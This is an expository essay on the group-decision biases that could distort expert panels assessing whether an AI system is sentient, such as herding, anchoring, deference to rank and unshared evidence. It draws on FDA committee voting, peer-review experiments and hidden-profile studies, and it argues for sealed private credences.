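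Separating the evidence is even harder on a real panel, because members don't all start at 50%. If the neuroscientist says 25% after hearing the philosopher say 70%, the others can't tell whether the neuroscientist has found some evidence for sentience or started at 10% and deferred a little. A private credence recorded beforehand would at least show where the neuroscientist started. Two members may also be reporting the same experiment, so the others could count it twice. Rounding to the nearest ten points loses weak evidence, and a yes-or-no vote loses even more.

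Herding matters most if the panel has to say whether the system is a sentience candidate, because that is a yes-or-no question. Even a panel that discusses credences openly should have its members answer that question simultaneously.

### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with students. One urn held two balls marked "a" and one marked "b", and the other held two marked "b" and one marked "a". A die roll chose the urn. Each student privately saw one ball drawn from it, which was then put back, so a single draw pointed to the right urn two-thirds of the time. The students guessed the urn aloud in turn and earned money for a right answer. Cascades formed in roughly seven out of ten rounds where the earlier guesses made them possible, and some settled on the wrong urn.

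Later work suggests that people are less ready to follow others than the model assumes. In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 experiments of this kind. When players would have done best, given how others actually behaved, to contradict their own signal, they earned only 53% of the available payoff, little more than they would have earned by choosing at random. The average player contradicted their own signal only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although doing so would have raised their expected winnings at anything above even odds. The third member of the 11-person panel, who has a "no" signal after two yeses, faces odds of 1.3 to 1 that the signal is wrong, so the average player in that position would have said no.

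This stubbornness costs the individual money but helps the group, because later speakers can learn from a verdict that still depends on the speaker's own evidence. It is unclear how far the result carries over to sentience. A student with a coloured ball knows exactly how reliable that evidence is, but a philosopher doesn't know how reliable their own opinion of a neural measure is, and might defer much sooner after hearing three neuroscientists agree about it.

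### The FDA changes how its experts vote

The best evidence from real experts comes from the FDA, which decides whether companies may sell new drugs in the United States. For difficult cases it consults advisory committees of outside experts, who usually spend a day on the data and then vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The votes are not binding, but the FDA followed about 82% of majority recommendations and 97% of unanimous ones, according to *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*.

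Until the summer of 2007, members of FDA advisory committees voted aloud in seating order. Since then they have voted simultaneously, at first mostly by raising their hands and later with electronic buttons, before saying how they voted and why. *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the FDA guidance that made the change official, cites Banerjee's paper and warns of "momentum" in sequential votes. It recommends a full discussion before the vote and none during it.

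Urfalino and Costa compared 38 ballots from the two and a half years before the change with 83 from the same committees after it, through the end of 2009. The share of unanimous ballots fell from 45% to 36%, but with so few ballots, that could easily be chance. The share in which at least 75% of members agreed, including unanimous ballots, barely changed, from 69% to 71%. Most agreement therefore seems to have come from the evidence, though sequential voting may have turned some large majorities into unanimous ones.

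Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, analyzed 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Panel members were unanimous on 48% of the questions they voted on sequentially and 29% of those they voted on simultaneously. Under sequential voting, a member was also about six percentage points more likely to vote the same way as the person before them.

Those comparisons do not establish herding, because experts who see the same clear data should agree. To separate herding from agreement based on shared data, Newham and Midjord fitted a model in which some members vote only on their own assessment and others also consider earlier votes. Unlike the simple cascade model, it lets private evidence vary in strength, so a member with strong evidence can resist a long run of opposing votes. The simultaneous votes show how much members agree when they can't copy each other,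 and how cautious each type of member is. The order of yeses and noes in the sequential votes then shows how much further agreement came from following earlier votes. Members voted in an order set by the seating plan, which was unrelated to observed characteristics such as their education.

They estimate that about half the members were open to influence from earlier votes, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would otherwise have voted the other way. Members who are open to influence change their vote only if their own evidence is fairly weak and the earlier votes point in the opposite direction. On a committee of 11, 9% is about one vote, which can turn 10–1 into 11–0. In their simulations, this much herding raised the share of unanimous outcomes from 9% to 25% when the drug's prospects started out even.

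Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, were more open to influence than regular ones (55% against 38%). A sentience panel convened for a single system would consist entirely of temporary members. Simultaneous voting had the largest advantage in the simulations when members' information was imprecise, and when herding members mistook earlier herd votes for independent judgments. Both conditions seem likely on a sentience panel.

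### Objections to the herding explanation

The switch to simultaneous voting also ended oral voting, and Urfalino and Costa think the importance of that has been underestimated. Members who voted aloud could attach conditions. In 2006 a committee voted on whether the painkiller Celebrex was safe for children with arthritis. The official result was seven yes, eight no and one abstention, but four of the seven yeses applied only to short-term use. Another member asked to vote "yes" for the short term and "no" for the long term, was told to choose, and said no. The count therefore put five people with much the same view on opposite sides. After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% of votes to 4.1%, perhaps because hesitant members could no longer give a conditional yes. The loss of conditional votes, rather than the end of herding, may explain some of the fall in unanimity.

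Credences would have suited those hesitant members better. In 1992 an Institute of Medicine committee considered having FDA advisers vote on a scale, such as one to nine, to show the FDA how strong their opinions were. It rejected the idea as too novel and formalistic, and preferred votes that forced each member to decide.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* explains the fall in unanimity differently, arguing that the new rule changed the discussion before the vote. Members who know that they won't hear the others' votes first have more reason to question them beforehand. Across 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, a computer measure of the range of topics discussed rose after the change. Members shared the speaking time more equally, and the proportion of questions they addressed to each other rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. A statistical analysis attributed 52.5% of the fall in unanimity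 to the broader discussion. The rest of the rule's effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a substantial amount of herding. The result still weakens Newham and Midjord's estimates, which use simultaneous votes to infer how well informed members were under the old rule. That inference is less secure if members learned more from the discussion after 2007.

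Later safety problems provide some evidence that the recommendations improved. Among drugs that the committees recommended and the FDA approved, 8.6% of those reviewed before the change later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with 3.4% afterwards. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious safety label, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. Approval rates did not fall, so the committees had not simply become stricter. There had been less time for problems to appear with the newer drugs, but an analysis that allowed for this still found far fewer boxed warnings, though no clear fall in withdrawals.

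Every FDA committee changed its voting rule at the same time, so there is no comparison group. The FDA was also tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in those years, after the scandal over the painkiller Vioxx. Unanimity still fell when the analysis covered only three years on either side of the change, which makes a slow drift in committee behaviour a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out something else that happened in 2007.

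*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* found that on an FDA panel for heart devices between 1997 and 2005, members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, which seems to contradict herding. But the analysis left out unanimous votes, where complete cascades would appear. Speaking order was also related to votes when members voted simultaneously, a more useful finding for a sentience panel. Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying each other's votes, but by then they have heard each other speak for hours. Sealing members' first credences before the discussion begins protects those credences from both influences.

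Theorists also object that a poorly informed member may do well to copy a better-informed one, which simultaneous voting prevents. Newham and Midjord do find that members differ in how precise their information is. But members can learn from colleagues during the discussion, when they can ask about the evidence instead of inferring it from a vote.

### FDA practice now

The 2008 guidance is not binding, and it lets those running the meeting choose the method of simultaneous voting. The recent argument has been over whether committees should vote at all. In 2023 Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, said that the committees' purpose was to give advice and not to produce "gladiator votes". Worst Pills, Best Pills quotes this remark in arguing for keeping the votes. FDA officials also defended the votes at a conference in February 2024, according to RAPS (2024), a society of regulatory professionals.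 The FDA held only seven committee meetings in 2025 and went against the committee's advice after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*.

FDA advisory panels have continued to vote in 2026. On 30 April a cancer committee voted 6–3 against one drug and 7–1 for another (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). In July another panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite weak evidence of benefit and safety (Fidler, 2026, *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*).

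Urfalino and Costa (2015), in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*, call the new procedure "secret-public" because each member's vote is secret until voting closes and is made public immediately afterwards. The FDA considers secret ballots generally unsuitable because it wants to know which expert holds each opinion. A sentience panel that copied the procedure would prevent cascades in the vote itself. But a member who expected to be the only one saying 50%, and knew that figure would be read out a minute later, would still have a reason to say something lower. The panel could avoid this by publishing individual credences under code names.

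## Anchoring on other members' figures and on senior members

Even a panel that votes simultaneously spends most of its time in discussion, and someone will eventually mention a number. Suppose the philosopher privately records a credence of 50%, hears the neuroscientist say 10%, and then writes 30%. Whether this change helps or hurts the panel depends on why the philosopher made it.

### Three reasons for the same movement

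One possibility is anchoring, in which people's estimates shift toward a number they have already seen, even an uninformative one. In the best-known demonstration, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

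The philosopher may instead have good reason to think that the neuroscientist is well informed. If the two members' errors are independent, the most accurate blend of their figures gives the other person's figure a weight of

w = (own error)² / ((own error)² + (other's error)²)

where each error is the typical size (the standard deviation) of that person's misses. If both typically miss by the same amount, w is one half and the philosopher should indeed write 30%. If the philosopher typically misses by 20 points and the neuroscientist by 10, w is 400/500, or 0.8, and the philosopher should write 18%. In that case stopping at 30% would be too stubborn.

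Or the philosopher may have deferred because the neuroscientist runs a famous institute. Deferring to rank does not make the panel more accurate unless the higher-ranking member has better information about the question.

All three explanations fit a move from 50% to 30%. To separate them, an experimenter would have to keep the number the same and change its source. The table shows whether each motive alone would make the philosopher move.

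| Source of the "10%" | Anchoring | Justified trust | Deference to rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random number generator | Yes | No | No |
| An unknown scientist who has tested the system | Yes | Yes | No |
| A famous professor who has not read the dossier | Yes | No | Yes |

No real panel can run this test on itself, and senior members usually do know more. A sealed second credence can still reveal one case, where a member defers only in public, agreeing with the professor aloud but writing 50% on the form.

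### Reviewers who saw invented scores

Most research on social influence uses students, who may be easier to sway than specialists. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, in *Social Influence among Experts*, tested specialists doing their ordinary work. They recruited 277 faculty members at seven US medical schools to review 47 short proposals for using computation on a health problem. Each reviewer first scored a proposal alone, on a scale where 8 was the best overall mark. Most then saw their own score next to an invented range, such as 2–5, presented as other reviewers' scores. The whole range was always above or below the reviewer's own score. A control group saw only their own scores. Everyone could then revise, although only the first scores counted towards the awards.

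Reviewers changed their score in 47.1% of the 393 reviews where they saw invented scores and in none of the 30 control reviews. About 87% of the changes were by a single point, and all but one went towards the invented scores. Changes this small can decide a close competition, and only two of six winning proposals would still have won on the revised scores.

The most-cited tenth of reviewers revised their scores about 24 to 27 percentage points less often than less-cited colleagues. Women revised about 13 points more often than men, although both had reported similar confidence and expertise before they saw the other scores. This gap was larger in fields with few women and disappeared where women made up about 60% of reviewers. Highly cited reviewers do not seem to have revised less because their judgment was better, since a reviewer's citation record was almost unrelated to how close their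 first score came to the average of the other reviewers' scores. Closeness to that average is a poor measure of accuracy, but the experiment had no better one.

Because the invented scores carried no names, reviewers could not have been deferring to a particular senior person. They may have been anchoring, or reasonably trusting what looked like several experts. The experiment does not show which, because no reviewer saw a number labelled as random. A reviewer aiming for accuracy should give more weight to an outsider's score, because people in the same discipline tend to make the same mistakes. Yet reviewers were about as likely to revise when the scores supposedly came from scientists who worked on similar topics (46.5%) as when they supposedly came from data scientists (47.2%). This is at most weak evidence that they were reacting to the number more than to its source, because they may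 have hardly noticed the label.

Members of a sentience panel can see the same figures and still have unequal influence on the result. In the earlier example, the panel's credences are 5%, 30%, 15% and 50%, and the mean stays at 25% when everyone moves halfway towards it. If the philosopher at 50% stays put and the other three move halfway, the mean rises to about 28%. If the neuroscientist at 5% stays put instead, it falls to 22.5%. After enough such rounds, the whole panel would settle on the original figure of the member who didn't move, even though nobody had asked the others to defer and the organisers had treated every member alike.

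### Do low figures pull harder than high ones?

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined that experiment with a second one that had more money at stake. Ninety-two reviewers scored 50 proposals for research on microbes and human health, with five awards of up to $50,000 each. The invented range was now 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9 on a nine-point scale, regardless of the reviewer's own score. Across both experiments, reviewers who saw lower scores cut their own by 0.76 points on average compared with those who saw scores close to their own, and reviewers who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45.

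That comparison is confounded by the reviewers' own scores, because a reviewer who gives top marks can only see lower scores and one who gives bottom marks can only see higher ones. In the first experiment, reviewers lowered very good scores 64% of the time but raised very bad ones only 24% of the time. This difference may be due as much to the kind of reviewer who gives very bad scores as to whether the other scores were higher or lower. Among reviewers who gave middling scores and were randomly shown higher or lower ones, the simplest estimates were 0.63 points down and 0.56 up, a gap small enough to be noise. When Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's changes across several proposals, the gap widened to 0.91 down and 0.51 up. Some asymmetry probably exists, but its size is uncertain.

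The reviewers' comments suggest how this could arise. Of the comments written after seeing lower scores, 85% dealt with the merits of the proposal, compared with 74% after higher scores and 62% after similar ones. One reviewer who had given a 5 saw that other scores ranged from 1 to 3, lowered the 5 to a 3, and then described a confounding factor the applicants had not controlled for. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists associate criticism with expertise and worry about looking lenient. So a low score prompts them to look again for a flaw, which they usually find.

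A low estimate on a sentience panel might work in the same way. A panellist who puts the chance that a chatbot is sentient at 40% risks looking gullible. After hearing a colleague say 5%, they may go back over the evidence for signs that the system is only imitating feeling. The colleague may not feel a similar need to look for overlooked signs of feeling after hearing 40%.

But a low credence differs somewhat from a bad review. Grant reviewers who want to avoid an embarrassing failure mark down risky work. Panel members with the same aim might worry more about having dismissed a system that suffered, and then a high figure, rather than a low one, would make them re-examine the dossier. The direction of any asymmetry depends on which mistake the members would be more ashamed of, and animal-behaviour scientists and engineers may well differ on that.

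The effect on the average would also be modest. Suppose members move halfway to the group mean when it is below their own figure but only 30% of the way when it is above, roughly the ratio in the full sample of reviews. The four credences become 11%, 27.5%, 18% and 37.5%, and their mean falls from 25% to 23.5%. Repeated rounds would lower it further. Organisers who hold sealed first and second credences can check whether the high members came down more than the low members went up, though members near 0% raise the same difficulty as the reviewers who gave bottom marks.

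### What a chair's record can show

Evidence about named senior people comes mostly from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates and has 12 voting members at full strength. In *Majority Rule, Consensus Building, and the Power of the Chairman*, Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea (2004) used the committee's records to reconstruct the interest rate each member wanted at each meeting from 1970 to 1978, when Arthur Burns was chair. They estimated that Burns had 40% to 50% of the weight in decisions, compared with about 8% under equal shares, although the other voters also had some effect.

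*How Monetary Policy Is Made* (Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues, 2023) extended the period studied, using transcripts of 268 meetings between 1966 and 1990. For every percentage point by which the chair wanted to change the interest rate, the committee's decision moved by more than 0.8 points. It moved about half as much for the other governors in Washington, and less still for the presidents of the regional banks. Members who formally dissented also had less influence at later meetings. A panel convened to assess a single AI system has no later meetings, but its members may expect the chair to edit a journal they submit to or review their grant applications.

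These estimates do not establish that members gave way. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the chair has always been in the majority on the committee, but this would also happen if chairs avoided proposing anything that might be voted down. Gary Richardson, a former official historian of the Federal Reserve, says in a report by KSMU (2026) that chairs gauge members' views in the weeks before a vote and adjust their own positions.

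Riboni and Ruge-Murcia (2020) model this point formally in *The Power of the Federal Reserve Chair*. If a chair privately wants to raise rates by a full point but knows that the committee will accept only half a point, the chair proposes half a point and everyone agrees. The transcript would look the same if a dictatorial chair had wanted half a point all along. In their model, the chair makes the first proposal, but if it fails, the committee's median member may get to make a counter-proposal, so the chair has to offer something that member will accept. Decisions under each of the five chairs from 1974 to 2008 fit this model better than one in which the chair dictates. The chair still gets a rate closer to his or her own preference than an ordinary member would.

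The Federal Reserve's records don't include the chair's private view before any informal consultation. A sentience panel that seals members' first credences would have that record. If the chair's sealed figure was 10%, everyone else's was near 40%, and the second figures cluster around 15%, readers can see that the other members moved toward the chair.

Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea's later paper, *The persuasive power of a Committee Chairman*, comes closer to separating trust from deference. It found that members stated rates closer to Burns's when he gave his recommendation early in the meeting, and that the strength of a member's response was related to personal and political loyalty to him. Loyalty should not matter if members were only learning from Burns's economic knowledge, so this looks partly like deference. It is not proof, since Burns may have spoken early at meetings where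 he expected agreement, and loyal members may already have shared his outlook.

### Speaking order, silent chairs and missing names

Having junior members speak first is an old remedy. Under the Mishnah, a compilation of Jewish law from about 200 CE, the most senior judge speaks first in property cases, but the junior judges speak first in capital cases. The US Articles of War of 1806 required officers on a court-martial to vote in order, starting with the most junior. Both junior-first rules let juniors give their verdicts before hearing a superior's. American courts-martial now vote by secret written ballot, which also prevents juniors from influencing each other.

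Speaking order can change how much a panel's record reveals, even when it doesn't change the verdict. Suppose a senior expert who is right 80% of the time and two juniors who are each right 60% of the time judge a yes-or-no claim on independent evidence. The senior's evidence shifts the odds by a factor of 4, and each junior's shifts them by a factor of 1.5. If the senior speaks first, a sensible junior will always agree, so every panel is unanimous and the record contains only the senior's evidence. If the juniors speak first and follow their own evidence when torn, the senior still decides the outcome, because the juniors' combined factor of 2.25 is less than 4. But a reader who started at even odds can now give the verdict a 90% chance of being right if both juniors agreed with the senior, and a 64% chance if both disagreed.

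No trial appears to have randomly assigned expert panels to a junior-first or senior-first order. The FDA's old sequential votes followed the seating plan, so they don't test the effect of rank. The nearest experiment, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), varied the opinion of the person who opened the discussion. It used borderline papers at a large machine-learning conference on which reviewers had already submitted differing scores. For a random half of the papers, the researchers asked the most favourable reviewer to start the discussion and later asked the least favourable to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. If the opening opinion swayed the other reviewers, the conference would have accepted more papers from the first group.

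The trial found no sign of this. Reviewers could ignore the requests and typed their comments at different times, so the setting was quite different from a professor speaking in a room. They had also committed to a score before the discussion, which Stelmakh and colleagues had predicted might weaken the first speaker's influence. If that explains the result, sealing credences first makes the speaking order matter less, whether or not juniors go first.

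Only the Burns study supports withholding the chair's view. This is also hard to do well, because a chair can reveal an opinion by choosing which objections to pursue, and members may have read the chair's papers. Organisers would do better to appoint a chair who has not taken a public position on the system and who does not submit a credence.

At a 2022 conference on uncertainty in AI, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups. Reviewers in one group could see who their fellow reviewers were, and those in the other could not. All reviewers submitted scores before a typed discussion. The researchers analyzed 484 papers that had both senior reviewers (professors and other established researchers) and junior ones (students and postdocs). They identified whose first score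 best matched the final decision, meaning the highest score if the conference accepted the paper and the lowest if it didn't.

With names showing, the best match was a senior reviewer alone for 50% of papers and a junior alone for 25%. With names hidden, the figures were 40% and 30%. The difference would arise by chance about one time in 25. Seniors wrote a slightly larger share of the reviews in the named group (63% against 60%), which may explain a little of the difference. Hiding names did not make people ruder, which organisers sometimes fear it will. Juniors posted about as often in both groups, while seniors posted somewhat more when anonymous.

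The trial had no independent measure of a paper's quality, so nobody knows whether the decisions were better or whether seniors deserved their extra influence. This gap is common. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* reviews such experiments and concludes that they show changes in behaviour more clearly than improvements in judgment.

Hiding names prevents members of a sentience panel from deferring to rank, but its main drawback is that it also prevents justified trust, since members can no longer tell which figure came from the person who examined the system's internal states. Organisers can recover some of that information by labelling each figure with its basis instead of a name, for example "has run tests on this model's activations" or "relies on the dossier's summary". On a panel of four, such labels would often identify the author, so organisers should probably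 circulate the reasons and keep the numbers sealed, which also prevents members from anchoring on them.

### When the senior member founded one of the theories

Suppose the neuroscientist is the panel's most senior member and founded a theory on which a certain kind of internal feedback makes a system sentient. No other member knows better what the theory implies about this system or has more to lose if the panel thinks little of the theory. The other members should therefore trust the founder on what the theory implies but discount the founder's opinion on whether it is true. Juniors-first rules and anonymous figures treat the founder's judgments on both questions the same way.

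A little arithmetic separates the two questions. A member's credence can be written as

P(sentient) = P(theory) × P(sentient if theory true) + P(not theory) × P(sentient if theory false)

where P(theory) is the theory weight, the credence that the member gives to the theory. The founder gives the theory 80%, thinks the system 60% likely to be sentient if it is true, and 5% if it is false. That comes to 49%. The interpretability researcher gives the theory 20%, agrees about the 5%, and at first puts the chance of sentience on the theory at only 10%, having misunderstood what kind of feedback counts. That comes to 6%.

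If the founder explains the theory properly and the researcher accepts the 60%, the researcher's credence rises to 16%, and this trust is justified. To reach 49%, the researcher would also have to adopt the founder's theory weight, and the founder's confidence is a poor reason to do that. People who found theories usually believe them, so a founder would probably say 80% whether or not the theory was true, and the likelihood ratio of the statement is close to 1. The researcher should instead directly examine the experiments that led the founder to the theory. If a founder volunteers that a recent result has damaged the theory, that deserves close attention, because founders are much less likely to say this when it is false.

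The stake can also raise or lower the 60%. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes research showing that reviewers are often harshest on work closest to their own. A theory's founder might insist that no chatbot has the right sort of feedback, or might welcome a famous AI system as its first artificial success. Someone who understands the theory but does not hold it should check the claim before it goes into the dossier.

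On a panel of four, the founder would be more useful as a witness than as a member. A witness can write that part of the dossier and answer questions for as long as the members like, without their own credence making up a quarter of the panel's average. A panel of 12 can keep the founder as a member, preferably alongside a defender of a rival theory, provided that the founder does not chair the panel and everyone has submitted a sealed theory weight before the founder speaks.

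## What discussion adds when members hold different evidence

A panel benefits from members who know things the others don't, such as a theory's founder or someone who has run a test or searched a dataset that nobody else has seen. Averaging the members' private credences does not spread that knowledge among them, so the average can be far from what the panel's combined evidence supports.

### Three members who all say 25%

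Suppose three members each start with a credence of 10% that a system is sentient, or odds of 1 to 9. Each then learns of one finding with a likelihood ratio of 3 and moves to odds of 1 to 3, or 25%. The average is 25%, and the panel appears to agree.

If all three learned of the same finding, 25% is the right answer. But suppose they learned of three different findings, and these are independent: given that the system is sentient, or given that it isn't, learning of one finding doesn't change how probable the others are. The odds should then triple three times:

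1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3

Suppose three panel members each start with a credence of 10% that an AI system is sentient, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each knows of one finding that triples those odds. If the three findings are different and independent, sharing them should triple the odds three times, to 3 to 1, which is a credence of 75%. If two of the members know of the same finding, the odds should triple only twice, which gives 50%.

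Averaging odds instead of probabilities would not help, since no average can exceed the highest figure that goes into it. Averaging cancels random mistakes, but these three members have made none, because each credence is right given what that member knows.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) use "synergy" for cases where learning other people's credences moves someone's own credence outside the range of everyone's original figures. In an example they borrow from the philosopher David Christensen, a doctor is 97% confident about the right dose of a drug, and a colleague who worked it out separately is 96% confident of the same dose. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence, even though the colleague has just confirmed the answer. They propose a rule called Upco, which multiplies the two doctors' odds and gives more than 99.8%.

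Without adjustment, Upco gives a strange result for the panel. Multiplying three sets of odds of 1 to 3 gives 1 to 27, or about 4%. The simple rule treats a report of 50% as neutral, so it counts each 25% as evidence against sentience. Easwaran and colleagues show how to correct for this with the example of friends planning a beach trip in Southern California, where it is sunny 80% of the time. A friend who gives an 80% chance of sun has added nothing to what everyone knew, so 80% is the neutral report. For n members who share a starting point, the corrected rule is:

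combined odds = (members' odds multiplied together) / (starting odds)ⁿ⁻¹

For the panel, (1/3)³ divided by (1/9)² gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75% again. The table shows how much the result depends on members' starting credences, provided any findings they have are independent.

| All members start at | What each member then learns | Each reports | The evidence together supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A finding three times as probable if the system is sentient | 25% | 75% |
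| 25% | Nothing relevant | 25% | 25% |
| 50% | A finding three times as probable if it is not sentient | 25% | 4% |

Organisers could rule out some of these possibilities by asking members for a starting credence before they open the dossier. They still wouldn't know whether the members' findings overlap. Easwaran and colleagues suggest that if five people's opinions are worth only three independent ones, each should get a weight of 3/5, applied as an exponent to their odds. But choosing the weight requires knowing how far the evidence overlaps, and the easiest way to find out is to have the members tell each other what they know.

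A minister who reads a list of published credences has the same problem and cannot question the members. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) argues that laypeople can sometimes use Upco to resolve disagreements between experts. It also cites a proof that Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own, but the proof covers opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin, and whether a given system is sentient is not such a chance.

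### When one fact changes what another means

On a real panel, members would have different kinds of findings. Suppose the interpretability researcher has found an internal state that tracks how badly things are going for the system. The animal-behaviour scientist has found that the system gives up points in a game to avoid an outcome labelled "painful", and gives up more when the label describes worse pain. Each finding has a likelihood ratio of 3, so both members go from 10% to 25%. The organisers have also added a specialist who has searched the training data for descriptions of such tests. The specialist's finding is not, on its own, evidence for or against sentience, so the specialist stays at 10%.

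The three credences average 20%. Combining the two positive findings gives odds of 1/9 × 3 × 3 = 1, or 50%. But the right credence depends on what the specialist found.

If the training data contained many descriptions of the test, a system that felt nothing might make the same trade-offs by imitation. The likelihood ratio of the behavioural finding might then fall to 1, and the combined credence would be 25%. If the data contained nothing similar, imitation would be a less likely explanation, so the ratio might rise to 6 and the combined credence to 67%. The specialist reports 10% in both cases, so any formula that uses only the members' credences gives the same result in both.

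The internal state may also cause the system to give up points. If so, anyone who knew about the state would already have expected the trade-offs to some extent, so the trade-offs add little new evidence. The combined credence should then be closer to 25% than to 50%, even if the training data contained no such tests. The researcher and the scientist could test this by suppressing the state and running the game again, but only if each knew about the other's work.

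### Hidden profiles

Psychologists call a problem a "hidden profile" when group members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each holds alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives a simple example. Three people must decide whether a suspect is guilty. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person sees more evidence of guilt than of innocence and votes "guilty". Together, however, they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

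Suppose three people are judging whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different fact that points to innocence. If the facts are independent and each shifts the odds by a factor of 2, each person goes from even odds to 2 to 1 for guilt, or 67%. The full evidence supports odds of 1 to 2, or 33%. Averaging the three probabilities gives 67%. Multiplying the three people's odds gives 8 to 1, or 89%, because it counts the incriminating facts three times. A sentience panel would be in this position if every member had watched the developer's impressive demonstration and each knew a different reason to doubt it.

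Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced an experiment on groups whose members hold different evidence in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. Students read about candidates for student body president, then met in groups to choose one. When every member had all the information, groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time, according to Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. When Stasser and Titus divided that candidate's good points among the members, most groups chose someone else, even though the members of each group still had all the information between them.

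In a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the profile was hidden than when every member had all the information, as *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports. Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021), in *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'*, report from the same meta-analysis that the amount of unique information a group pooled correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, while the extent to which it concentrated its discussion on unique information correlated at only 0.25. That suggests organisers should worry more about whether a fact comes up than about how long members spend on it. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, reached a similar conclusion with groups of three who had to work out which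 of two professors had received a teaching-award nomination. Only the amount of unshared information that members discussed affected the quality of their decision.

Panelists who want the right answer can still reach the wrong one. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, researchers gave group members the same preferences and paid them for good choices, but most groups chose the inferior option.

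These experiments exaggerate the problem in one respect, because the researchers gave each member a set of facts that pointed the wrong way. Nobody has arranged a sentience panel's evidence like that. In the example of three members at 25%, everyone's evidence pointed in the right direction and the average was just too cautious. But experts from different fields do hold different facts, and an organiser can't tell beforehand which way the missing facts point.

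### Why groups talk about what everyone knows

Chance partly explains why groups spend more of their discussion on facts that everyone knows. Suppose each member who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it. On a panel of four, a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. A fact that all four know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because it is missed only if all four leave it out. With 12 members, a fact that everyone knows comes up about 99% of the time, while one that a single member knows still comes up 30% of the time. Earlier studies reviewed in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony* found that larger groups do tend to spend a greater share of their discussion on common knowledge. In the paper's own experiment, with groups of three to six, neither group size nor discussion length significantly affected performance.

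After someone mentions a fact, other members who know it can confirm and repeat it. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* notes that groups mention and repeat shared arguments more often than unshared ones. This is a problem because people easily mistake repetition for additional evidence.

Members also have social reasons to discuss facts the group already knows. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that people think better of each other's abilities when they exchange facts that both already know. Leaders, experts and others with high status have less need to impress, so they raise unshared facts more often. A junior interpretability researcher with an odd result about one network layer would therefore be the least likely to mention it, so the chair should ask that person directly.

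Finally, members judge new facts by whether they fit the view they already hold. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments in which people rated a bogus partner as more competent when the partner sent facts that supported their own preference. This favourable feedback then led to more discussion of such facts. According to a calculation in another study they review, almost half of groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even after exchanging all their information, because members would stick to their initial preferences.

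### What happens when members hear each other's preferences first

Most meetings begin with people saying which way they lean. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010), in *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, tested whether this harms group decisions. In three experiments, participants worked alone on a hidden-profile task with fictitious fellow members. Only some were first shown those members' supposed preferences. All then received the information that the other members supposedly held, so everyone had what they needed to find the best option.

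Nicholson and colleagues report that 61% of participants who had not seen other members' preferences solved the problem, compared with 28% of those who had. Seeing the preferences did harm even when one of the invented members preferred the correct option. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the information that followed. In *Don't start group discussions by sharing initial preferences*, Jarrett (2010) describes a memory test that supported this explanation. The experiments also ruled out the explanations that participants were defending their own position or had too much to read.

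In the fourth experiment, 180 students met face to face in 60 groups of three to choose a job candidate. Of the groups that had to exchange facts about the candidates before stating their preferences, 40% made the right choice, compared with 7% of those that stated their preferences first. Most groups failed even when they exchanged facts first, so withholding preferences at first is only part of the solution.

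These results support recording private credences and keeping them sealed while members exchange evidence. This gives organisers an independent record without discouraging members from listening to each other. If the philosopher learns before the interpretability researcher's presentation that the other three members are all below 10%, the philosopher may pay little attention to it.

This is an inference, because the experiments tested how people are affected by learning others' preferences, not by writing down their own. Keeping the figures sealed does not reduce the risk that members become committed to a figure they have written.

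A more serious objection is that disagreement can be useful. Nicholson and colleagues list minority dissent among the conditions that have improved both the exchange of information and the decision. If nobody knows that the panel disagrees, members may not look for what they have missed. But the face-to-face groups that did better also stated their preferences, after first exchanging the facts. A panel can likewise let members argue openly about their conclusions once everyone has heard the evidence.

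### Getting the evidence out

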